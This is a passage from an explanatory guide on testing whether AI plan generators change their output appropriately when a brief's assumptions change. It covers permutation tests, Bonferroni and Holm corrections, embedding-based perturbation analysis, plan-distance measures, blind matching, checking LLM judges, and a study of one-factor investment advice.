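A small overlap between the groups quickly weakens the evidence. If one power-cut plan had only two such steps and one ordinary plan had four, the difference would fall to 2.5, three of the 70 splits would be at least as extreme, and the p-value would be 0.043. If that power-cut plan had only one such step, the difference would be 2.25, seven splits would be at least as extreme, and the p-value would be 0.10.

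The test assumes *exchangeability*, which means that if the change has no effect, any order of the eight plans is as likely as any other. The assumption fails if the reviewer generates the original plans in June and the altered ones in August, after the supplier has updated the model, because a difference between them could then come from the update rather than the power cut. It is safer to alternate between the two briefs on the same day, with the same settings and a fresh session for each plan.

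### Few runs and many tests

The number of runs limits how low the p-value can go, because the real split is always one of the possible splits, even when the two groups don't overlap at all.

| Runs per brief | Possible splits | Lowest p-value, direction predicted | Lowest p-value, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
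| 5 | 252 | 0.0040 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |

The first row compares one old plan with one new plan. The p-value can't fall below 0.5, however different the two plans look. The last column applies to any measure that treats both groups alike, such as the absolute difference. Swapping the groups in any split then gives the same value, which doubles the lowest possible p-value.

With ten runs per brief there are 184,756 splits, and software usually tries a random sample of them. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that researchers in genetics often got the next step wrong. If *b* of *m* random shuffles are at least as extreme as the real result, many programs report *b/m*, which can be zero. The safe formula is

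*p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)*,

which adds the real arrangement to the count. The error looks trivial, but in a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none of them had any effect. More shuffling doesn't make up for too few plans either. With three runs per brief, about 500 of every 10,000 shuffles simply reproduce the original split or an equally extreme one.

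Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. In the genetics example, there are six altered briefs, each tested at a threshold of 0.05. If no change has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/6 ≈ 0.0083. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, even though the six tests aren't independent, since they all use the same original plans.

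The table shows that four runs per brief can never meet that threshold and five can only just meet it. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a plan includes home visits, the result passes if none of the five original plans includes them and all five power-cut plans do, because the p-value is 1/252 = 0.004. If one original plan also includes them, the p-value rises to 6/252 = 0.024 and the result fails. Each predicted part of a plan is also a separate test, so six changes with three predictions each make 18 tests and lower the threshold to 0.0028, which requires at least six runs per brief.

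*Holm's method*, one of the less strict corrections, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) applied it to 320 permutation tests on the answers to altered puzzles. The easier remedy for a reviewer is to test fewer things and choose changes that should have a large effect.

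When a target change gives no significant result, the generator may have ignored the assumption, or the reviewer may have too few plans. If home visits appear in one of five original plans and four of five power-cut plans, the p-value is 0.10. With the same proportions in ten plans of each kind, it is 0.012. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on testing AI agents, recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few runs. This verdict matters even more for control changes, where the reviewer hopes to find no difference, because three runs per brief with a Bonferroni correction can never produce a significant result.

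Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per task, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 10 per cent risk of missing the fall. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, testing 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj therefore uses *sequential tests*, which check the evidence as runs come in and stop once it is strong enough, and reports 78 per cent fewer runs in trials of the software. A reviewer can't get the same saving by adding plans until an ordinary p-value drops below 0.05, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. The sound way to follow up a borderline result is to repeat the whole comparison with fresh plans. The result may well differ, since *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that conclusions can shift when the only change is which outputs the researchers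 happened to draw.

### Comparing whole outputs

Counting steps works when the reviewer knows what to count. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a more general four-step test, *distribution-based perturbation analysis*, which compares whole outputs. It needs only the outputs, so a reviewer can use it on a commercial generator.

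1. **Draw the outputs.** The tester generates *k* outputs from the original prompt and *k* from the altered one.
2. **Measure the similarities.** An *embedding model* turns each output into a long list of numbers, which works like a direction in space, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The tester scores each pair of outputs by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the two directions are the same and falls as they diverge. Pairs of original outputs give the within-brief similarities, of which there are *k(k − 1)/2*. Pairs with one output from each prompt give the *k²* cross-brief similarities.
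3. **Compare the two sets of scores.** If the alteration had no effect, an original output should resemble an altered one about as much as it resembles another original. The tester measures how far the two sets of scores differ, and this number, *ω*, is the effect size.
4. **Shuffle the labels.** The tester reassigns the 2*k* outputs to two groups at random, recalculates *ω* each time, and finds the p-value with the (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) formula.

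For *ω*, Rauba and colleagues use the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. Let *P₀* be the distribution of the within-brief scores, *P₁* that of the cross-brief scores, and *M* the average of the two. Then

*JSD(P₀, P₁) = ½ KL(P₀, M) + ½ KL(P₁, M)*, with *KL(P, M) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / M(x)]*.

*KL*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far *P* is from *M* by adding up, over every possible score *x*, how much more or less common *x* is in *P* than in *M*. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

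Five heat-wave plans from each brief give ten within-brief and 25 cross-brief similarity scores. To keep the arithmetic short, we can sort the scores into "high" and "low". Suppose eight of the ten within-brief scores are high, but only five of the 25 cross-brief scores are. Then *P₀* is (0.8, 0.2), *P₁* is (0.2, 0.8), *M* is (0.5, 0.5), and the divergence is 0.28. The plans from one brief are much more like each other than like the plans from the other brief. Whether 0.28 is unusual depends on how often shuffled plans give a divergence at least that large.

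The tester shuffles the outputs rather than the similarity scores because the scores aren't independent. An odd plan from the original brief lowers all four of its within-brief scores and all five of its cross-brief scores. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), by the same three researchers, describes an earlier version of the method that shuffled the scores. Shuffling also saves money because it reuses the same 2*k* outputs, and generating new ones is usually the main cost.

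### The role experiment

Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a healthcare question. They put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of it and compared the answers with those to the plain question. They expected four medical roles to make little difference, and four others (a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for NeurIPS, an AI conference) to change the answers. This is how many roles in each group gave a p-value below 0.05:

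| Model | Medical roles, out of 4 | Other roles, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 |
| SmolLM-135M | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's answers shifted significantly for the comedian and the NeurIPS reviewer, but not for the child or the robot. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the larger models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, behaved largely as expected and the smaller ones did not. That is mostly fair, although Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, matched GPT-3.5. The table covers 72 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05, three or four would be significant by chance if no role had an effect. A Bonferroni correction for eight roles lowers the threshold to 0.00625, so GPT-4's result for the comedian (p < 0.001) remains significant, but its result for the reviewer,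 reported only as p < 0.01, may not.

The effect sizes are hard to interpret without the p-values, because two small samples of similarity scores never match exactly, so the divergence is above zero even when nothing has changed. For GPT-4, the effects were 0.20 to 0.25 for the medical roles, none of them significant, and 0.32 for the comedian. GPT-4's effect of 0.27 for the child was not significant, but GPT-3.5's slightly smaller effect of 0.26 for the robot was significant.

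### When any rewording changes the output

A permutation test can show that two prompts lead to different outputs, but the cause may be the wording and not the assumption. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small Llama model whether "RA Fisher", a statistician, was great, and then whether "R.A. Fisher" was. Over 168,700 answers to each question, the model said yes 87.0 per cent of the time to the first and 94.8 per cent to the second, with a p-value of practically zero. (In the caption to these results, the second question ends "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not explain the whole difference.) Few users would care about such a distinction, but a test with enough runs will detect it.

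Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found the same problem in research on bias. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time. Rewording a single sentence changed 14.1 per cent of the answers, so the first figure doesn't by itself show that the model is sensitive to gender.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues made four kinds of edit to 100 patient descriptions and asked two Llama models three yes-or-no questions about each. They drew ten answers per prompt and ran a permutation test for each of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The edit had an effect beyond run-to-run variation in 14 combinations, but in 12 of those the effect was indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase meant to preserve the meaning. The two comparisons used different statistics, which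 may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2. Some paraphrases may also have altered the meaning, which would make the comparison too strict.

The reviewer should include a few reworded copies of the original brief and check that the power cut changes the plans more than the rewording does. The rewording should alter about as much text as the power cut did. On one question, Yang and colleagues found that paraphrasing 5 per cent of the text changed 6 per cent of the answers, and paraphrasing 60 per cent changed 14 per cent.

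Acharyya and colleagues turn this into a formal test. The tester estimates how often each of several equivalent prompts produces a certain answer, then measures the distance from the altered prompt's rate to the nearest of those rates. For example, home visits might appear in 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the plans from three wordings of the original brief, and in 90 per cent of the power-cut plans. The distance is then 60 points, and rewording is an unlikely explanation. When there are few runs of each wording, adding more wordings can hide a real effect, because one of the estimates may fall close to the altered prompt's rate by chance.

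### True and false positive rates

Rauba and colleagues also score a model using both target and control changes. They described a patient by details such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and asked the model for recommendations on heart disease under the guidelines of NICE, the British body that advises on treatment. The target changes altered cholesterol or diabetes enough to move the patient to a risk level for which the guidelines recommend something else. The control changes altered the patient's name or a detail that shouldn't affect the advice. One sample pair changes the body mass index from 30 to 29.

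For a threshold *α*, the two rates are

- *true positive rate* = the share of target changes with a p-value below *α*;
- *false positive rate* = the share of control changes with a p-value below *α*.

Suppose five of six target changes to the heat-wave brief give a significant result, as does one of four control changes. The rate of significant results is then 83 per cent for target changes and 25 per cent for control changes. Raising the p-value threshold can increase either rate but never lower it. Plotting the target rate against the control rate at every threshold gives a curve. The area under it is 1 when every target change has a lower p-value than every control change, and about 0.5 when both kinds of change shift the model's output equally.

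In this experiment, Phi-3 was the best model if the tester accepted a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and Mistral-7B was the best at 5 per cent. Rauba and colleagues advise using the area only to compare models on the same task.

A "false positive" here may be a real effect. When a control change has no effect, the permutation test gives a false alarm in at most about 5 per cent of cases at a threshold of 0.05. If the rate for control changes is well above that, the test is probably working and the generator really does write differently when the patient's name changes. In effect, the true positive rate measures responsiveness and the false positive rate measures failures of invariance. Estimating either rate takes many changes. With four control changes, the false positive rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so a rate of 1 per cent is useful to somebody choosing a generator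 for a whole organisation, but not to a reviewer with one plan.

### Where the method is weak

All the models in these experiments are now old, so the results show how the method works but are weak evidence about current generators. A more lasting problem is that the result depends on which embedding model and distance measure the tester uses. Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with four embedding models. With OpenAI's Ada, three of the eight roles had a significant effect. With each of the other three models, all eight did, including "doctor" and "nurse", although the effects for the medical roles were small. In one comparison of distance measures, two roles were significant by the Jensen-Shannon divergence and all eight by the energy distance. Testers should therefore choose the embedding model and distance measure before generating the plans, so that they can't try several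 combinations and pick the one that gives the result they want.

The method also found fewer shifts with longer prompts. Rauba and colleagues varied the length of the prompt from 100 to 900 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). None of the eight roles had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens. That is little more than a page of text, and a city's brief could easily be longer. The experiment doesn't show whether the test missed real changes or whether one added sentence matters less in a long prompt.

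Long outputs are probably a problem too. The sample answers in the heart-disease experiment are about a paragraph each, whereas a heat-wave plan may be many pages long. An embedding of the whole document combines the one section that should change because of the power cut with a dozen that shouldn't. The reviewer could embed each section separately, which would require more tests and a stricter threshold, or count something specific, as in the test on eight plans.

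The p-value doesn't show whether a change was right. If the generator reacted to the power cut by adding four more air-conditioned libraries, the difference between the plans would be just as statistically significant.

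## Judging whether the right parts of the plan changed

Once the reviewer knows that two groups of plans differ by more than chance, someone still has to work out how they differ. A generator can rewrite every sentence of a plan for outdoor workers and still have staff phone them at home when they are at work.

### Cosmetic and substantive change

A *cosmetic change* alters how the plan reads, such as its tone, vocabulary or the audience named in the headings. A *substantive change* alters what people would do if they carried the plan out: the steps, their order, the resources, the deadlines or the measures of success. Suppose the original plan includes "Staff phone each older resident every morning." If the new plan has "Staff phone each outdoor worker every morning", the change is cosmetic, however often the new audience appears. If it has "Employers start shifts at five and stop heavy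 work at noon", the change is substantive. In doubtful cases, the reviewer can ask whether the manager of the phone service would run the working day differently under the new plan.

Researchers who study personalised writing make a similar distinction. A scoring guide in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) gives only 2 out of 5 to an otherwise generic response that mentions a detail about the user superficially. *Personalized Deep Research* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) scores the choice of topics, examples and order separately from tone, style and formatting.

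A good adaptation for a new audience can also keep the content the same. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes writing for an audience as adapting a text to its readers while preserving the intended information. This suits the city's leaflet, which should give everybody the same medical advice, but it isn't enough for the plan as a whole, because different people need different measures.

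The amount of changed text is a poor measure of how much a plan's commitments have changed. Changing "staff will visit" to "staff will visit if time allows" adds only three words but removes the city's commitment. A new three-page chapter on resilience may add no tasks. Embedding similarity has the same weakness because it combines changes in wording and changes in commitments into one number.

### Turning a plan into a list

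To compare the substance, the reviewer reduces each plan to a list of *elements*. An element is one commitment, such as who does what and when, what the city will spend, or how it will measure success. The reviewer should decide how finely to divide the plans before reading any of them. Six libraries can count as one element or six, and the choice affects every number that follows. Preferably, whoever writes the lists should not know which brief each plan came from.

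One of the original heat-wave plans might give this list:

1. cooling centres in libraries on day one;
2. cooling centres in libraries from day two;
3. phone calls to everyone on the register on day one;
4. phone calls to everyone on the register from day two;
5. free transport;
6. a leaflet with health advice;
7. total spending of €300,000;
8. a comparison of deaths with the last heat wave.

The *Jaccard similarity* of two lists *A* and *B* is the number of elements they share, divided by the number of different elements in the two lists together:

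*J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*.

*J* is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. If the plan for the power cut replaces the libraries from day two with buildings that stay cool without electricity, and changes nothing else, the lists share seven of their nine distinct elements, and *J* is 0.78.

Another plan might keep the libraries and the phone calls despite the power cut, but replace the comparison of deaths with a satisfaction survey. Its similarity to the original is also 0.78, although it changed the wrong part. The similarity score is more useful when the reviewer separates the elements predicted to change from those predicted to stay. For the power cut, elements 2 and 4 should change and the other six should stay.

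| Plan for the power cut | All elements | Elements that should change | Elements that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the cooling and the phone calls | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0/4 = 0 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Changes only the cooling | 7/9 = 0.78 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Changes only the measure of success | 7/9 = 0.78 | 2/2 = 1 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

The best of the three plans has the lowest overall similarity. There is no general threshold for a good score, because how much a plan should change depends on the assumption.

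Plans from the same brief won't reach a similarity of 1 either. In the earlier example of twenty optional measures, each included in nine plans out of ten, two plans have a similarity of about 0.82, because on average they share 16.2 of the 19.8 measures that appear in at least one of them. The permutation test of Rauba and colleagues accounts for this variation, and it works with Jaccard similarity in place of embeddings.

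### Plan distances in automated planning

Automated planning is an older branch of AI in which a program searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers in the field needed to measure how different two plans are, mainly so that a program could offer the user a varied choice. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) sets out three measures, each running from 0 for plans that match to 1 for plans that have nothing in common.

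The *action distance* is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of actions. If one plan consists of actions *a₁*, *a₂* and *a₃* and the other of *a₁*, *a₂* and *a₄*, they share two of four actions, so the distance is 0.5.

The *causal-link distance* uses the same formula but compares the reasons for actions rather than the actions. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines a causal link as a triple ⟨producer, fact, consumer⟩, in which one action (the producer) brings about a fact that another action (the consumer) needs. For example, a robot moves to a room, which puts it in the right place to prepare an object for grasping. In the heat-wave plan, a clerk updates the register, which makes the phone numbers current so that staff can make their calls.

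The *state distance* compares what is true after each step. If *s* and *s′* are the sets of facts that hold at the same point in the two plans, their distance is

*Δ(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′|*,

and the distance between the plans is the average over all the steps. When one plan is shorter, the tester can either count each missing step as a full difference of 1 or assume that the shorter plan's final state continues. The choice makes a difference. In an example by Nguyen and colleagues, two plans with no action in common have an action distance of 1, but a state distance of 0.72 by the first rule and 0.5 by the second.

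Together, the action and state distances can distinguish a change of means from a change of ends. A phone call and a home visit are different actions, but both can lead to the state "somebody has checked on this person by noon". After the power cut, a good plan should have different actions from day two onward but reach nearly the same states. A plan that dropped the phone calls without replacing them would differ in both actions and states.

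These comparisons are easier to make for a planning program than for a city. Nguyen and colleagues point out that comparing actions takes no further information about the problem, but comparing states requires a way to simulate the plan, and comparing causal links requires a theory of what each action requires and causes. Nobody has such a theory for a written heat-wave plan, but the reviewer can list actions for the whole document and work out causal links by hand for the few parts that should change.

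The action measure also counts a change of names as a change of plan. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares two plans for moving crates between depots that are identical except that one uses truck 0 and the other truck 1. Nine of the 15 actions in each plan involve the truck, so the plans share only six of 24 different actions and their similarity is 0.25, although most people would regard them as the same plan. A control change such as a new city name has the same effect, because every library gets a new name. Replacing names with neutral labels, such as "library 1", before comparing the lists fixes this.

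In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) give an example of how much names can obscure the similarity between two plans. A language model wrote an eight-step plan for stacking blocks, and only one of its steps matched the six-step reference plan. After the researchers swapped the names of two blocks throughout, the model's plan contained all six reference steps in the right order, plus two unnecessary ones. The swap mattered in that puzzle because the original plan tried to lift a block from the wrong place. Neutral labels are therefore safe only when the names make no difference. The researchers also match each step with at most one reference step so that a generator can't raise its score by repeating itself, and reviewers should do the same.

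The other mistake is to ignore order. Abdelwahed and colleagues show two plans for a planetary rover that have the same ten actions in different orders, and their action similarity is 1. Ignoring order would be a serious flaw in a test that changes the city's goal from reducing deaths to relieving hospitals, because the main prediction there is a new order of priorities. The *longest common subsequence*, which Armony and colleagues use alongside their pairing, can detect such a change. It is the longest series of elements that appears in the same order in both plans, with gaps allowed. If the priorities change from calls, centres, transport, leaflet to centres, transport, calls, leaflet, the Jaccard similarity is still 1, but the longest common subsequence has only three of the four elements.

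A reviewer is better off putting these measures in a table than combining them into one number. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a way to get a single number for robots, whose plans can surprise the people around them. Researchers measure how far the robot's plan is from the plans a person expected, ask people to score the robot's plans, and fit a formula that predicts the scores from the distances. This method would take far more scored plans than a city is likely to have.

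### Predicted and observed changes

For the power cut, the reviewer has five plans from the original brief and five from the altered one. The table shows how many plans in each group contain each item (the results are invented).

| Item | Prediction | Original brief | Power-cut brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool rooms that need no mains power, from day two | Appears | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Predicted, and occurred |
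| Staff visits to addresses on the register, from day two | Appears | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Predicted, but did not occur |
| Library cooling centres on day one | Stays | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Stayed |
| Basic health advice in the leaflet | Stays | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Stayed |
| Total cost within the budget | Stays | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Changed in two plans, against the prediction |
| A mention of the power cut in the introduction | Not counted | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Cosmetic |

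The second row is the most valuable result. All five power-cut plans still have staff phoning people every day, and none has a backup. The calls depend on a causal link in which electricity makes the phones work. The altered brief removed the electricity, but the plans kept the calls. A reader could easily miss this, because the introduction discusses the power cut at length and the section on cooling handles it well.

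The reviewer should check the prediction before counting the missing visits as a failure. If most people on the register have mobile phones and the local network has enough backup power, the calls might work for another day.

The budget row is harder to interpret. Even if the power cut had no effect on costs, both overspent plans would fall in the power-cut group in 22 per cent of random splits, so the reviewer can't confidently attribute the overspending to the power cut. But overspending is a fault in any plan, and a reason to check the original plan's costs as well.

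The table also shows that this plan generator accounted for the power cut when it planned the cooling but ignored it when it planned how to reach people. A single verdict on "the electricity assumption" would therefore be misleading.

### Blind matching

A reviewer who knows which brief produced each plan tends to find the expected differences. In a *blind matching test*, the reviewer instead receives unlabeled plans in random order and a list of the possible briefs, then matches each plan to a brief. If the reviewer does no better than chance, the change probably had little visible effect. This is the desired result after a control change, whereas the reviewer should succeed after a target change.

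A judge who knows that five plans came from each of two briefs has a 1 in 252 chance of matching all ten plans to their briefs by guessing, as in the permutation test.

In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used blind matching to evaluate XstrAI, a system that explains medical predictions to different readers. A separate program estimates a person's risk of diabetes or stroke, and a method called SHAP gives each fact about the person, such as age or weight, a number for how far it raised or lowered the prediction. XstrAI uses these numbers to write three narratives, one for the patient, one for a clinician and one for a data scientist. All three use the same evidence, so the audience is in effect the only assumption that changes.

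The judges were three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. For each of 208 cases, each judge received the three narratives in random order and assigned one to each audience. Random guessing would match 33 per cent of the narratives correctly on average, and all three in 16.7 per cent of cases. Each judge matched all 624 narratives correctly.

Musicco and colleagues take this as a sign that the narratives differ in content and framing, not just in headings or tone. They concede that the task may have been easy for such capable models. A more specific problem is that they removed anything that would identify the system but left the style, numbers and technical vocabulary, which differed a lot between audiences.

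| Narrative written for | Average length in words | Reading level (US school grade) | States the patient's measured values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 162 | 12.1 | No |
| Clinician | 151 | 17.1 | Yes |
| Data scientist | 232 | 15.7 | Yes |

A judge could probably get most of the narratives right by assigning any text without measured values to the patient and the longer of the other two to the data scientist. A judge who did this would learn nothing about whether the explanation had changed in substance. Musicco and colleagues also did not give the judges narratives from a simpler system that only has the audience's role in its prompt, and those narratives might also have scored 100 per cent.

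Another of their measurements is better evidence of substantive change. In the patients' narratives, factors that a person can change, such as body mass index, appeared 0.62 places higher on average than in the SHAP ranking, and fixed factors such as age appeared 0.31 places lower. The order hardly changed for the other two audiences. The patients' order makes sense for somebody who wants to know what to do.

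Perfect matching doesn't mean that the narratives were accurate either. A language model checked whether the narratives described each factor as moving the risk in the direction given by SHAP. The clinicians' and data scientists' narratives agreed with SHAP almost completely, but the patients' narratives scored only 0.70. Some of the gap may come from plain wording that the checker couldn't interpret. But at least one draft gave high blood pressure and gender as reasons for a positive prediction when both had made that prediction less likely. XstrAI's internal reviewer caught the error.

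The study also included 15 people: five medical specialists, five data scientists, and five people without medical or technical backgrounds who stood in for patients. Each read six narratives written for their own group and rated them from 1 to 5. Clinicians gave 4.7 for how well they understood the explanation and 4.1 for trust. The stand-in patients gave 4.2 and 3.0. These ratings give some indication of how readers liked the narratives, but nobody in the study did the matching task or read a narrative written for another group, so a patient might have rated the clinician's version just as highly.

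For plans, the reviewer can make the test much stricter by giving the judge the lists of elements, with the audience's name removed, instead of the documents. If a judge can match the full documents but not the lists, the generator probably made mostly cosmetic changes. Even a judge who matches every list correctly may miss something that should have changed. In the power-cut example, the judge would score 100 per cent from the cool rooms alone, without noticing that the phone calls were still there. The reviewer can delete the section on cool rooms from every plan and run the test again on what remains.

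### Testing the judge

People and language models can both make mistakes when they extract the elements, match the plans or decide that two steps are equivalent, so a reviewer who uses a language model for this work should test it first. *Super Research* (Dong, You and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model judge on long research reports. A language model removed one to three facts from each report, which should lower its score, and added one to three relevant facts to another copy, which should raise it. The *responsiveness rate* measures the judge rather than the report generator, and is the share of reports whose score moves in the right direction.

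For *N* reports, with *S(rᵢ)* as the score of the original report and *S(rᵢ⁻)* as the score of the copy with facts removed, the rate is

*RR = (1/N) · (the number of reports with S(rᵢ) − S(rᵢ⁻) > 0)*.

The formula for added facts is the same with the sign reversed. A score that doesn't move counts as a miss.

Dong and colleagues applied this to 120 reports, written by 12 AI systems on ten tasks each. A language model that rated the reports from 0 to 10 for breadth and depth had responsiveness rates between 14.8 and 22.2 per cent. The alternative, a *graph metric* that counts how many facts and conclusions from a prepared network appear in a report, had rates between 57.4 and 79.6 per cent.

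A judge that randomly raised or lowered its score would be right half the time. The model judge was right far less often, so in most cases its score probably didn't change. One missing fact in a long report is easily too small to lower a score from 7 to 6. The same problem is likely when a model rates two heat-wave plans out of ten and one of them leaves out a home visit.

The graph metric had an advantage because the facts that the testers removed and added came from the same network it checks. But a reviewer with a written prediction has a similar advantage, since they also know which elements to look for. The result therefore gives some support for asking a judge "does this plan include visits from day two?" rather than "how well does this plan handle the power cut?" The exact rates deserve less confidence, because none of the four corresponds to a whole number of reports out of 120. All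 four do correspond to whole numbers out of 54, so the sample may have been smaller than the description suggests.

Agreement between judges can't replace this kind of test. A judge that gave every plan a 7 would be perfectly consistent but have a responsiveness rate of zero. Agreement also depends on the question. The three judges in the XstrAI study always agreed on the audience of a narrative, but when they ranked 14 systems by how well they wrote for clinicians, their agreement was only 0.34 for diabetes and 0.45 for stroke, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is a common minimum. Their agreement on writing for patients and data scientists was at least 0.82. Musicco and colleagues attribute the low figures to the variety of acceptable clinical styles rather than to errors by the judges. This is plausible, but the rankings can't confirm it.

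Using people as judges takes much more time and money than using a model. If a planner needs half an hour to turn each of the 35 plans from the one-at-a-time design into a list, the work takes more than two working days, whereas a model can do it in minutes. Dong and colleagues describe expert review as rigorous but too slow and expensive to use at scale, although they give no figures for its cost or error rate. Neither they nor Musicco and colleagues had people and models do the same judging task, so the two studies can't show which makes fewer mistakes. People can catch errors from automatic comparison, as Terragni's group did when they checked apparent failures by hand. But people also get tired, and a planner may well overlook a missing home visit by the thirtieth heat-wave plan.

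A reviewer can test either kind of judge in about an hour by making twenty copies of one plan, ten with a single element changed or removed and ten with only the wording changed. The judge then compares each copy with the original. The first ten show how often the judge misses a real change, and the other ten show how often it mistakes a rewording for a real change.

Misses matter most when a prediction seems to have failed. The reviewer can check a judge's report that a plan contains home visits in seconds, because the judge can quote the sentence, but a judge who reports that there are none has nothing to quote. In the power-cut example, the reviewer should therefore read the contact sections of all five plans before concluding that the generator left the visits out.

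## Plans that ignore what should matter

The heat-wave plan that still includes phone calls after the power fails is an invented example, but researchers have found similar failures in the output of real AI systems. The most detailed study concerns investment advice, which should depend on a client's age, income, debts and goals.

### Investment advice for 1,000 synthetic clients

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models act as financial advisers. The models were the older GPT-4o and the full, Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4. Each brief contained a client profile and a menu of 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. The model chose products, divided the client's money among them, and explained how the profile had led to its choices.

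Ross and Lo created the 1,000 profiles by Latin hypercube sampling, which left the clients' characteristics almost unrelated to one another. The correlation between age and savings, for example, was only 0.025. Real 70-year-olds tend to have more savings than real 25-year-olds, so with real clients it would be hard to tell which of the two a model had used.

As with the heat-wave plan, nobody has a correct answer to compare the portfolios with. Ross and Lo therefore make a modest prediction that the right portfolio shouldn't depend almost entirely on one fact about the client. They base this on the standards for suitable advice, which cover a client's capacity to take risks as well as their willingness. They call it *heuristic collapse* when a decision that should draw on many facts depends on only a few.

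Ross and Lo fitted *surrogate models* to the recommendations to find out which facts counted. A surrogate is a simpler statistical model that predicts the generator's output from its input. Here, the output is the percentage of the client's money that goes into one of seven asset classes, such as equities (shares in companies). For each asset class, they used ridge regression or a random forest, whichever predicted better. Ridge regression adds up a weighted effect for each fact, and a random forest averages many decision trees, which sort clients by one fact at a time. *R²* is the share of the variation in the percentages that the surrogate predicts. If it is low, the surrogate hasn't captured how the generator sets the percentages, so it is unreliable evidence of which facts counted.

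The surrogate gives each of the *k* facts an importance score, which Ross and Lo convert to shares *s₁* to *sₖ* that add up to 1. *Feature concentration* is the sum of the squared shares:

*FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²*.

Economists use the same formula to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. The concentration is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 when ten facts are equally important, and 1 when a single fact decides everything.

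Because the shares are squared, the largest one makes up most of the total. For GPT-4o's equity percentages, the client's self-reported risk tolerance had a share of 88.2 per cent, which contributes 0.882² ≈ 0.778. Clients rated their risk tolerance on a four-step scale from conservative to aggressive. If six other facts divided the remaining 11.8 per cent equally, they would add only 6 × 0.0197² ≈ 0.002, bringing the total to 0.780, the figure Ross and Lo report. The surrogate's *R²* for equities was coincidentally also 0.882. The client's answer about risk tolerance therefore largely determined how much GPT-4o put into equities.

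The full GPT-5.4 used the profile more evenly. For each asset class, the table gives the most important fact and that fact's share. The fact is risk tolerance unless the cell names another.

| Asset class | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with web search | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | 88.2% | 80.8% | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| Tax-advantaged accounts | Education goal, 83.8% | Education goal, 60.7% | Education goal, 72.5% | Education goal, 61.4% |
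| Cash and savings | 82.4% | 42.1% | Liquid assets, 29.8% | Liquid assets, 47.7% |
| Fixed income | 74.4% | 75.0% | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Real estate | 51.6% | 49.3% | 32.5% | 40.8% |
| Alternatives | 37.3% | 28.1% | Liquid assets, 21.5% | Liquid assets, 21.3% |
| Target-date funds | 26.1% | 38.5% | Retirement goal, 20.0% | Liquid assets, 17.8% |

In their summary, Ross and Lo say that aggressive clients get equities and conservative clients get bonds, with risk tolerance accounting for 57 to 88 per cent of the predictive weight. In their tables, however, its share for equities falls below that range with GPT-5.4 (55.3 per cent) and Mini (53.5 per cent), though not with Nano (68.9 per cent).

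### What web search changed

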